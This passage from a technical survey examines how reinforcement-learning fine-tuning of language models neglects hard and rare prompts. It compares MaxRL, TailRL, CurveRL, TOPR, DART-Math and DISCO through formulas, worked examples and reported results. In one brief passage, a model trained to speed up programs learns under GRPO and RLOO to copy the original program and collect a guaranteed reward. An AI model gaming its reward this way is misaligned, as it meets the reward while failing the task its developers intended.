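| Expected reward | $1$ | 108.2 | 3.6 | 30 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 19.7 | 1.75 | 11 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 5.6 | 1.4 | 4 |

Only the ratios within a row can be compared between rows, because a higher learning rate would shorten all the times in a row by the same factor. For very small $p$, the training time grows like $1/p$ under expected reward, $2/\sqrt{p}$ under GRPO's weight and $\log(1/p)$ under maximum likelihood. Starting from $p=0.001$, the times are 1,013, 63 and 7.9, respectively. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for linear models, where reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ but supervised training needs only about $\log(1/\sigma)$.

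All three rows assume fresh outputs. Reward-weighted fine-tuning on a log has a different problem. Its objective for one prompt is $p_0\log p$, where $p_0$ is the logging policy's success rate, so in the example

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p_0\,(1-p).$$

If the untuned model produced the log, the first step is the same as under expected reward. After that, training on fresh samples speeds up as the model succeeds more often, but the number of successes in the log stays fixed. Training on the log takes about 560 units of time to raise the success probability from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 4.7 from 0.3, a ratio of 118. Hard prompts therefore fall even further behind than they do when training on fresh samples.

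Dividing each record's reward by its prompt's logged success rate would lower the ratio to 4, the same as for maximum likelihood. This requires several logged outputs per prompt. The writing assistant's log has only one draft for most prompts, so the company could at best estimate the success rate for a whole group of prompts.

### Estimating the maximum-likelihood weight

In fresh training, the success rate is also unknown, and dividing by an estimate of it could go badly wrong when $p$ is small. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, found a simple way around this, which they call MaxRL. They sample $N$ outputs to a prompt, count the $K$ correct ones, and average over only those:

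$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\quad\text{if } K\ge 1, \qquad \hat g = 0 \quad\text{if } K=0.$$

The usual estimator for expected reward divides by the number of samples, $N$, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes. With 16 samples and one success, the correct output gets a weight of 1/16 under expected reward and 1 under MaxRL. With eight successes, each correct output gets 1/16 under expected reward and 1/8 under MaxRL. MaxRL thus gives a total weight of 1 to every prompt with at least one success.

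Whenever there is a success, the average over correct outputs has expected value $\nabla_\theta\log p = \nabla_\theta\, p/p$. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. Multiplying the two gives the weight

$$w_N(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

This is 1 for $N=1$, the same as for expected reward, and approaches $1/p$ as $N$ grows. Using more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise.

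The same weight follows from pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. Pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$ and has the gradient $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta\, p$. Dividing by $k$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{pass@}k = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

MaxRL therefore trains for success within one attempt, two attempts and so on up to $N$, while expected reward keeps only the first term.

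With few samples, the difference from exact maximum likelihood is large because $w_N$ cannot exceed $N$. At $p=0.001$ and $N=16$, $w_N$ is about 16, compared with 1,000 for exact maximum likelihood. In the logistic example, 16 samples give a ratio of about 7 between the hard and the easy prompt, which is better than the 11 from GRPO but worse than the 4 from exact maximum likelihood.

Tajwar and colleagues used fresh outputs in all their experiments. They began with image classification, where ordinary supervised training maximises the exact likelihood. Expected-reward training made little progress from a low initial success rate, even with many samples, whereas MaxRL came close to matching supervised training. In a maze task with a million different mazes, MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than RLOO, a policy gradient method for expected reward, with 128 samples per maze.

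They also trained a model with 360 million parameters for up to 50 passes through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them at around 30. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a larger set of about 50,000 maths prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k.

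That saving depends on being able to pick out the correct answer from many attempts, as a program can for a maths problem. A user of the writing assistant normally sees one draft, so the single-attempt gains are more relevant. The benchmark scores don't show which prompts improved, but during training MaxRL found at least one correct answer for more of the prompts than GRPO did.

### Rewards with more than two values

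MaxRL needs rewards of 0 and 1, but edit distances and many other rewards have a whole range of values. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it by turning every possible threshold $\tau$ into its own pass-or-fail test. For rewards between 0 and 1, the two objectives are

$$J_{\mathrm{expected}} = \int_0^1 \Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\mathrm{tail}} = \int_0^1 \log\Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau.$$

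The gradient of the second objective divides each reward threshold's contribution by the probability of exceeding it, so thresholds that the model rarely exceeds get more weight.

TailRL was tested with fresh outputs on mazes, with full reward only for a shortest path and partial credit for ending near the goal. Varying the amount of supervised training beforehand produced starting models that found a shortest path between 0.01% and 1% of the time. At the lowest starting rates, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably, but TailRL succeeded. The methods performed similarly once the initial success rate was high enough.

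In another test, a model had to rewrite slow programs to run faster. A wrong program earned a reward of 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original. At first, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO soon taught the model to copy the original program, which guarantees a reward of 1. TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, higher than GRPO and RLOO, even though those methods are designed to raise expected reward. But TailRL's rewrites were wrong more often, which would be a serious drawback for a user who gets only one rewrite.

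### Is there a best weight?

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, are sceptical that any of these weights is special. They prove that many popular algorithms that train on fresh outputs maximise the average of $h(p)$, where $h$ is an increasing function whose derivative is $w(p)$. Plain policy gradient has $h(p)=p$. Rejection sampling, which averages over the correct answers and skips prompts that have none, has an $h$ close to $\log p$. GRPO has an $h$ close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Davis and Recht also show how to construct an algorithm for almost any $h$.

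If the policy is flexible enough, all these objectives have the same optimum, with every prompt at $p=1$. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to the identity, which gives expected reward. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

Their argument is about where training ends if it reaches the global optimum, but real runs usually stop long before every prompt reaches $p=1$. They accept that $h$ may affect the path, and in the logistic example the path accounts for the whole difference between a ratio of 30 and a ratio of 4.

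The optimum can also depend on $h$ when the policy is not flexible enough, but the effect may be small. In the earlier example, the assistant must use one style for everyone. If we treat the rewards there as success rates and replace $p$ with $\log p$, always using the common group's preferred style is still best, but only by a small margin. So giving more weight to low success rates doesn't always help a group that is both rare and badly served.

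Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, object to fixed weights for a different reason. Early in training, most success rates may be close to zero, so a weight that depends only on $p$ can be nearly the same for prompts the model will soon learn and prompts still far out of reach. They call this weight collapse. The exact weight $1/p$ separates small success rates, since it is 1,000 at 0.001 and 100 at 0.01. But the objection applies to the version developers can actually run, because MaxRL with eight samples has average weights of 7.97 and 7.73 at those rates.

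They also reject the statistical case for maximum likelihood. Its classical guarantees assume that the data come from a fixed population, but in reinforcement learning they come from the policy, which changes during training.

CurveRL instead sets the weight by comparing each prompt with other recent ones:

$$w(p) = \frac{f(p)}{F(p)}.$$

Here $F(p)$ is the share of recent prompts with a success rate of at most $p$, and $f(p)$ is the density of prompts at that rate. Suppose that, among recent prompts with both correct and wrong answers, 40% had one correct answer in eight and 20% had two. The weights for these two groups are then in the ratio $0.4/0.4$ to $0.2/0.6$, or 3 to 1. With a weight of $1/p$, the ratio would be 2 to 1 whatever the shares.

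Sun and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on fresh answers to maths problems, with eight samples per prompt. The averages over five benchmarks were:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% |

The gain from GRPO to MaxRL independently confirms Tajwar and colleagues' result. CurveRL improves on MaxRL mostly in pass@64, and its single-attempt accuracy is only 0.2 points higher. Sun and colleagues say that the choice of weight depends on how much a developer cares about the hardest prompts.

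Larger weights also make training noisier. When a prompt has a single success among its samples, the update depends on that one output, and a larger weight amplifies its peculiarities. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, analyses the family $w(p)=p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=0$ gives expected reward and $\gamma=1$ gives maximum likelihood. Zheng proves that the best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, on the performance measure, and on how easily each prompt's success rate changes. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't establish a good value of $\gamma$ for real models.

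### What the KL penalty does to hard prompts

A penalty for leaving the reference model holds back hard prompts even if training reaches the optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula for the optimal policy gives a success rate of

$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every prompt. For $\beta=0.2$ the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. This raises a success rate of 0.3 to about 0.98, but raises 0.01 to only 0.60 and 0.001 to only 0.13.

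More training would not help, because these values are already optimal for the penalised objective, whether the data is logged or fresh. Reducing the penalty to $\beta=0.1$ does help, raising the hardest of the three prompts to 0.96.

The weight matters here too, because Davis and Recht's argument about a shared optimum no longer holds once there is a penalty. For an objective $h(p)$, setting the derivative to zero gives

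$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{h'(p^*)}{\beta}.$$

Expected reward has $h'=1$, so the log-odds of success rise by 5 for every prompt. With $h(p)=\log p$ they rise by $5/p^*$, where $p^*$ is the prompt's final success rate, so the rise is larger for prompts that end with a low rate. The two harder prompts then reach success rates of 0.82 and 0.66, instead of 0.60 and 0.13 under expected reward.

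### Ray interference

So far, each prompt's success rate has depended on its own parameter. When prompts share parameters, learning easy prompts can also lower the success rates of hard ones. Schaul and colleagues call this *ray interference*. They demonstrate it with the small example from the previous section, in which two contexts need different actions but a shared parameter makes the same action more likely in both.

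Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the success rates in the two contexts, and let $a_k = J_k(1-J_k)$. Training on expected reward with fresh actions gives

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = a_1(2a_1-a_2), \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = a_2(2a_2-a_1).$$

Suppose the first context is hard, with $J_1=0.05$, and the second is easier, with $J_2=0.3$. Then $a_1=0.0475$ and $a_2=0.21$, so $J_2$ rises at a rate of 0.078 while $J_1$ falls at a rate of 0.005. Schaul and colleagues call such a situation *winner-take-all*.

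The first context can recover once the second is almost perfect, because $a_2$ is then close to zero. By then $J_1$ may be very low, and it rises at a rate of only about $2a_1^2$. At $J_1=0.01$ that rate is about 0.0002, so the average reward hardly changes for a long time. If both success rates start near zero, more than half of the starting directions are winner-take-all. With eight contexts, the model tended to learn the remaining ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

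The plateaus require both interference and slow learning at low success rates. Supervised training on the correct actions avoids them because it replaces the factor $J_k(1-J_k)$ in each gradient with $1-J_k$. An exact maximum-likelihood weight has the same effect because dividing by $J_k$ cancels the extra factor. With either method, both success rates in the example would rise, at rates of 0.057 and 0.095.

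Reward-weighted fine-tuning on the model's own logs would begin with the same fall in the hard context as under expected reward, because the two methods take the same first step. Only the later recovery should be easier, because successes stay in the log.

The evidence for ray interference in large language models is indirect. Qu and colleagues use ray interference to explain why their model learned a hard maths problem slowly alongside an unrelated easy one. Nguyen and colleagues found that learning concentrated on problems the model could already solve, and suggest training only on problems with low success rates. Both findings fit the theory, but other kinds of interference could produce them. Schaul and colleagues themselves note that many complex reinforcement-learning systems show no plateaus.

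### Prompts with no successful sample

No weight can help when every sampled output for a prompt fails, because all the rewards are zero, and so are GRPO's scores and MaxRL's update. This often happens even when the success rate $p$ is above zero. With 16 samples, the chance that all fail is $(1-p)^{16}$, which is 85% at $p=0.01$ and 98% at $p=0.001$. Qu and colleagues gave their untuned model 32 attempts at each problem in a large maths collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

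They then selected problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and tried several ways to train on them with fresh outputs. Training directly for pass@k solved no more of them than ordinary training, and larger $k$ made the results worse. Rewarding more varied outputs made the model's writing increasingly random but did not help it solve more problems.

TailRL's success on mazes with a 0.01% success rate doesn't contradict this. Its partial credit gave failed paths different rewards, and what the model learned on one maze could help it on others.

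A run of failures also doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail 128 times in a row 28% of the time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes problems that a model had never solved in testing but learned abruptly, sometimes after thousands of training steps per problem. In a large mixed dataset, the model may not see any one problem often enough to learn it this way. The paper recommends starting with a reward that gives partial credit.

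To help the model learn from hard prompts, Qu and colleagues add the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt. They choose the shortest opening that lets the untuned model succeed at least once, then train on equal numbers of prompts with and without an opening. The model still learns only from its own fresh outputs, but some of them are now correct. It also got better at solving the problems without help. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the model's habit of going back over earlier steps, which teaches it to continue from many points in a solution.

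Training on a log doesn't generate new attempts. If the log holds only failures for a prompt, reward-weighted fine-tuning has nothing to reinforce, and filtering for good outputs removes the prompt. But a log can also contain good answers that the current model would almost never produce, if they came from a stronger model or from users. For example, it can include a user's rewrite of a bad grant application. Supervised training on such corrections could help the writing assistant in the same way that the short supervised phase helped the models in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

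## How logging and filtering thin out hard prompts

The writing assistant's log has only one draft for most prompts, so in a group with a 10% success rate, about nine prompts in ten contribute nothing to reward-weighted fine-tuning. If the model generated new drafts during training, it could retry these prompts later, when it may have learned something useful from others. Training on the log can still improve the model on the failed prompts, but only through parameters they share with other prompts.

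### Share times mean reward

For one prompt, let $\bar r(x)$ be the mean reward of the logging policy's outputs. Reward-weighted fine-tuning follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \bar r(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{\bar r(x)}.$$

The target $\tilde\pi$ is the logging policy with each output's probability multiplied by its reward and rescaled. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, use this identity to show that each step pulls the policy towards $\tilde\pi$ with strength $\bar r(x)$. The total weight of all prompts in group $g$ is $w_g\,\bar r_g$, the group's share of the records times its mean logged reward.

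Suppose the log has 1,000 records from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 900 | 100 |
| Success rate | 60% | 10% |
| Successes | 540 | 10 |
| Share times mean reward | 0.54 | 0.01 |

B has 10% of the records but only 1.8% of the successes, so it supplies only 1.8% of the training signal. As in Kallus's theorem, this imbalance would not matter if the policy could fit every prompt separately and were trained for long enough.

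The small number of successes also makes B hard to evaluate. The relative standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ records is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pn)}$, which is 30% for B and about 3% for A. B's true success rate could plausibly be from 4% to 16%, while A's is probably between 57% and 63%.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward, but it changes reward-weighted fine-tuning. With rewards of 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the weights in the example become 1.44 for A and 0.11 for B, a ratio of about 13 to 1. But B's extra weight comes from imitating failures, and successes make up only 18% of its target.

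Mukherjee and colleagues also test a version that standardises the rewards for each prompt, as GRPO does. If all prompts in a group have the same success rate, positive weight is then split about 15 to 1. Standardising requires several logged outputs per prompt. It also gives failures negative weights, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on expected reward.

When rewards have more than two values, a fixed log also limits how far a hard prompt can improve. Suppose a good draft earns 0.9, an ordinary one earns 0.6, and the logging policy writes a good one 1% of the time. The target $\tilde\pi$ multiplies the odds of a good draft by only 1.5, so even a perfect fit to the log raises its probability to 1.5%. If the company then generated and scored new drafts from the tuned model and trained again each round, the odds would rise by the same factor each time, and good drafts would become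 the majority after 12 rounds.

Wang and colleagues prove that such rounds eventually reach the best output, for a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list. They also find a case where holding the outputs fixed for a while speeds up training. If the best of $K\ge 3$ outputs starts with a small probability $x$, training that samples new outputs at every step first moves towards the second-best output and gets stuck, so it needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. With a suitable number of steps between rounds of sampling, training needs only about $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$ steps. But the proof assumes unlimited samples, so every round's data includes even the rarest good output, which a real log of a hard group may not contain.

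### Importance weighting when coverage is thin

*Importance weighting*, the correction by the ratio $u=\pi/\pi_0$, also gives an estimate of how well a new policy would do on a single group:

$$\hat J_g(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,r_i.$$

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a review of learning from fixed records, explains that the estimate is right on average if the log has *coverage*, meaning that the logging policy gives some probability to every output the new policy might produce. Even then, the estimate can be very noisy.

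Suppose 4 of B's 100 records are letters in a plain style, and one of them succeeded. The other 96 are in the usual style, and nine of them succeeded. The company wants to evaluate a policy that would write half its letters in the plain style. If the logging policy used that style 4% of the time, each plain letter gets a weight of 12.5 and each usual one about 0.52. The new policy's estimated success rate is then 17%. It would be 5% if the successful plain letter had failed, and 30% if one more plain letter had succeeded. With nine times as many records, the outcome of one plain letter would change the estimate by only 1.4 percentage points.

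This noise is easy to overlook because B counts for only a tenth of the overall average. A policy chosen for its high overall estimate may be close to the best for A but bad for B.

Long outputs make the problem much worse, because $u$ is a product with one factor for every token. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token letter just 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole letter is about 17,000. In Jiang and Xie's analysis, the error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^H/n}$, where $C$ is the largest ratio at a single step and $H$ is the number of steps. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) conclude in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that weighting whole outputs this way is impractical for language models. Clipping the ratios reduces the noise but undervalues the outputs that the new policy favours most relative to the logging policy.

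### Pessimism

The standard remedy for thin coverage is *pessimism*, preferring outputs whose value the logged data support well. Jiang and Xie explain it with a choice between a few options, each with some logged rewards. A pessimistic rule picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound rather than the one with the highest average reward.

In the letter example, the plain style succeeded 25% of the time and the usual style 9%. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals are 0.6% for the plain style and about 4% for the usual one, so the pessimistic rule keeps the usual style. With nine times as many records and the same success rates, the lower ends would be about 12% for the plain style and about 7.5% for the usual one, and the rule would switch to the plain style. B therefore stays close to the logging policy only because there are too few records.

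Such caution is justified because a rule based on the averages alone would often pick a style that had merely been lucky. If the plain style really worked only 5% of the time, four letters would still include at least one success in 19% of logs. With ten such rarely used styles, at least one would have a success in 87% of logs.

Jiang and Xie prove that the pessimistic choice falls short of any other option by at most the gap between that option's true reward and its lower bound. The pessimistic choice is therefore at least nearly as good as any option the log covers well. Those options may include many good alternatives for a common group, but for a rare group they may include little except what the logging policy usually did, which usually failed if the group is also hard.

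### Learning from failures

Ninety of B's 100 records are failures, which reward-weighted fine-tuning ignores when the rewards are 0 and 1. They could teach the model which mistakes to avoid. The obvious way to use them is to change the reward for failure to −1, which gives the objective

$$\sum_{y\ \mathrm{correct}}\pi_0(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{y\ \mathrm{wrong}}\pi_0(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

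*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second part of the objective has no upper limit, so training can raise the objective forever by driving the probability of one logged failure towards zero. When a model trains on fresh samples, it stops producing a failure once that failure is unlikely enough, and training then stops lowering its probability. But a logged failure stays in the data, so every pass lowers its probability further. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way, most of its solutions were malformed by the end.

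The TOPR method multiplies the weight of each failure by the ratio $u$, capped at 1. A failure that is a tenth as likely under the current policy as under the logging policy therefore counts a tenth as much. Successes keep their full weight even when they are unlikely under the current policy, so training can restore a good answer that the policy has almost stopped giving.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on 16 logged solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths questions from GSM8K, all generated before training began. TOPR outperformed naive training on the failures, as well as two established methods, PPO and DPO. Training on the successes alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR, mostly because it left more test questions with few or no correct answers. Training on failures can therefore help on hard prompts if the method limits their influence.

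How much influence they should have depends on the baseline $c$, which on logged data does more than reduce noise: it changes the balance between successes and failures. If a fraction $p$ of the records are successes and the rewards are 1 and −1, the effective fraction becomes

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)c}.$$

TOPR worked best when successes made up an effective 10–20% of the data, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. But groups with different success rates need different baselines. In the log with groups A and B, 55% of the records are successes. A baseline of about 0.75 would bring the effective fraction for the whole log down to 15%. For A it would be 18%, but for B only 1.6%, and Le Roux and colleagues found that accuracy also drops when the fraction is too low. (They varied the mixture for a whole dataset, so the effect on one group is an extrapolation.)

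When the model generated new solutions between rounds of training, keeping only the first correct solution to each question and filling the rest of the data with failures raised GSM8K accuracy from 75.4% to 79.6%. This worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model still had few correct solutions to learn from.

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) seem to give the opposite advice, which is to emphasise successes when the outputs come from another policy. Their method doesn't use the ratio $u$, so a failure's weight doesn't shrink as the failure becomes less likely. They rely on a low baseline instead. For a policy with separate parameters for every output, they prove that the critical baseline is the logging policy's mean reward. If the baseline is below that value, training ends at a policy that is at least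 as good as the logging policy and usually still gives a variety of answers. Otherwise, the policy typically collapses to a single answer, which may not be the best one.

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, generating new answers every 250 steps, a setup between training on logged answers and training on fresh ones. All seven runs with the baseline at each prompt's mean reward collapsed. Runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable, and the researchers tentatively recommend lowering the baseline by about this much.

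On very hard prompts, the correction can also reinforce failures. With rewards of 1 and −1, a prompt with success rate $p$ has a mean reward of $2p-1$, so setting the baseline 0.1 below the mean gives each failure a weight of $0.1-2p$, which is positive when the success rate is below 5%. According to Arnal and colleagues' theorem, a prompt that starts at a 10% success rate would end with only correct answers, but one that starts at 1% would reach 21% before the next round of sampling.

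Lowering the baseline is a form of pessimism. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that it amounts to adding ordinary imitation of the older policy's outputs. For a version with a KL penalty, Cao and colleagues prove that with this imitation, the log only needs to cover the policy that the developers want to match, whereas their guarantee would otherwise require good coverage of every policy that training might choose.

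*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later reported mixed results. When the training data came from an older version of the policy, Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven maths benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It gained nine points on a MATH test set and five on GSM8K, but lost about four on AIME 2025, which has difficult competition problems. This pattern is consistent with imitation holding back progress on the hardest prompts, but the method also gained three points on a set of olympiad problems, so difficulty can't fully explain the results.

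TOPR also needs the probability the logging policy gave each output, which a product's log may not include. *ASymPO* (2026) finds that without these probabilities, successes and failures can contribute on different scales and no longer balance each other, which again makes training unstable.

### Filtering maths problems

Developers of maths models often build a fixed set of outputs by rejection sampling, using a program to check the answers. The same share-times-success rule applies, because when they make the same number of attempts at every problem, they get far more correct solutions to easy problems than to hard ones.

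*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set that includes new solutions to the MATH training problems. People had graded these problems from Level 1 to Level 5, the hardest. Level 5 was the largest group in the original set, but 51.1% of Level 5 problems had no new solution in MetaMathQA, and only 10.5% of the new solutions were for problems at that level.

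Most of the missing problems were probably solvable. Tong and colleagues gave DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a seven-billion-parameter model, repeated attempts at 500 MATH test problems. It solved 90% of them at least once with just over 100 attempts per problem, and more than 99% with enough attempts.

They therefore let the number of attempts depend on the problem. In the *Uniform* version, the model keeps trying until it has 40 correct solutions to each problem. In *Prop2Diff*, the target is proportional to how often the model fails the problem, up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest and at least one for the easiest. Both versions have a cap on the number of attempts. Tong and colleagues then trained four models on each dataset and compared them with models trained on an equally large dataset, about 590,000 examples, from ordinary rejection sampling with the same generator. All the training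 was supervised and on fixed outputs. The accuracies in percent were:

| Model trained | MATH, ordinary | MATH, Uniform | MATH, Prop2Diff | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, Uniform | GSM8K, Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.6 |

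Across six benchmarks, Prop2Diff raised average accuracy by 4.5 points for each of the two smaller general models, but by only about one point for DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, so new problems would help them more than new solutions. Prop2Diff slightly lowered accuracy on the easier GSM8K for all four models, while Uniform did not lower it for any of them.

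Hard problems seem to need many example solutions, not just one. When Tong and colleagues added one correct solution for each problem that ordinary rejection sampling had missed, MATH accuracy barely changed. On GSM8K, by contrast, guaranteeing one solution per easy problem in a small Prop2Diff dataset raised accuracy by about eight points. Producing many solutions to hard problems takes a lot of computing. Tong and colleagues needed about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on a single A100 graphics processor to build their two datasets, although they estimate that 5 million attempts would meet the Uniform target for over 90% of the problems.

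The models in this 2024 study are now old, but developers still face the same imbalance. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a Qwen maths model solved about 40% of the problems in a newer dataset, DeepMath, almost every time and failed about 18% almost every time. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) follows the DART-Math approach, giving every problem two attempts, then 10 more if both fail, then 100 more if those fail too. For a problem with a success rate of 1%, the extra attempts raise the chance of at least one correct solution from 2% to about 68%.

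Other papers leave unsolved problems out of supervised training. *Aryabhata* (2025), which trains a model for an Indian entrance exam, found no correct solution in four attempts for 31,470 questions and used those questions only in later training on newly generated outputs. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, keeps a query only if some but not all of four attempts succeed. This filter would keep about 84% of prompts that the model solves 60% of the time, but only about 34% of those it solves 10% of the time.

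A newer approach generates more hard problems as well as more solutions. *QueST* (2025) trains a model to write difficult programming problems by sampling several candidate problems and keeping the one on which a solver's answers disagree most. This fits Tong and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models need new problems.

All these remedies require a way to score new outputs. The writing assistant's developers could generate 100 new drafts of a grant application after a user rated the first one poorly, but that user would not be there to rate the new ones. A reward model could rate them instead, but if it were trained on the same log, its training data would include very few good grant applications.

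## Experiments on skewed mixtures and logged decisions

In the DISCO study, Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on several prompt mixtures to measure how having a small share of the mixture affects a prompt group. They used GRPO on fresh outputs, and their main model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Each run used 4,000 prompts from four domains: maths problems, factual questions (Natural Questions), multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB). The balanced run had 1,000 prompts from each domain. The other four runs each took 75% of their prompts from one domain and about 8%, or some 330 prompts, from each of the others. An exactly correct answer earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0.

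### What the skewed runs lost

The accuracies, in percent, were as follows. GSM8K and MATH both test the maths domain.

| Test set | Balanced | Maths-heavy | IMDB-heavy | NQ-heavy | ARC-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.60 | 87.80 | 90.90 | 89.40 | 88.80 |
| GSM8K | 57.94 | 58.98 | 56.88 | 56.22 | 55.29 |
| MATH | 23.82 | 24.38 | 23.54 | 23.36 | 22.46 |
| NQ | 14.90 | 13.96 | 13.85 | 16.57 | 14.16 |
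| ARC | 47.44 | 45.99 | 45.90 | 46.58 | 48.29 |
| Average | 46.74 | 46.22 | 46.21 | 46.43 | 45.80 |

The largest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 57.94 in the balanced run to 55.29 in the ARC-heavy one. The averages fell by only 0.3 to 0.9 points, partly because the common domain improved. The untuned model averaged 42.80, so balanced training gained 3.9 points and the skew removed between 8% and 24% of that gain. Zhou and colleagues don't give the untuned model's accuracy on each dataset, so a rare domain may have improved less than it could have, or it may have become worse than before tuning.

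Differences this small could be noise, since the study reports one score per mixture and no error bars. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise. If exactly one of the two models was right on a fifth of the questions, the 2.65-point drop would be about two standard errors.

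Training runs also differ by chance. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports three runs per method for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a larger model that Zhou and colleagues also used. After training on GSM8K, the model's ARC accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of 0.65 to 5.67 points, depending on the method. Even at 0.65, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, about the size of many differences in the table.

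On every test set, the best of the four skewed runs is the one trained on the most prompts from that domain, which is more convincing than any single difference in the table. If the shares made no difference and the four domains were independent, this would happen about once in 256 times. The same pattern appeared with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen1.5-MoE, but the other three models have exceptions. After training on 75% film reviews, Qwen3-0.6B classified only 50.3% of reviews correctly, no better than random guessing. A domain's share of the training prompts therefore seems to matter, but for the main model the effect was only one to three points, and the study can't measure it precisely.

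Because every run had 4,000 prompts, a domain with a smaller share also had fewer prompts. The losses could come from its small weight in each training step or from having only 330 examples.

### Weights for rare and hard prompts

DISCO is also the name of Zhou and colleagues' remedy, which multiplies each reward by a domain weight and a difficulty weight:

$$r' = r\;\log\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{w_d}\Big)\;\frac{1}{\hat p+\epsilon}.$$

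Here $w_d$ is the domain's share of the prompts, $\hat p$ is the fraction of sampled answers to the prompt that are correct, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer's score is its scaled reward minus the average scaled reward for the same prompt. DISCO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation because that division would cancel both weights.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the square of the logarithm and the plain inverse, $1/w_d$. At the shares they used, the domain weights are:

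| Domain weight | Common domain (75%) | Rare domain (8.3%) | Ratio | Common domain's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.85 | 2.57 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Squared logarithm | 0.72 | 6.60 | 9.2 | 25% |
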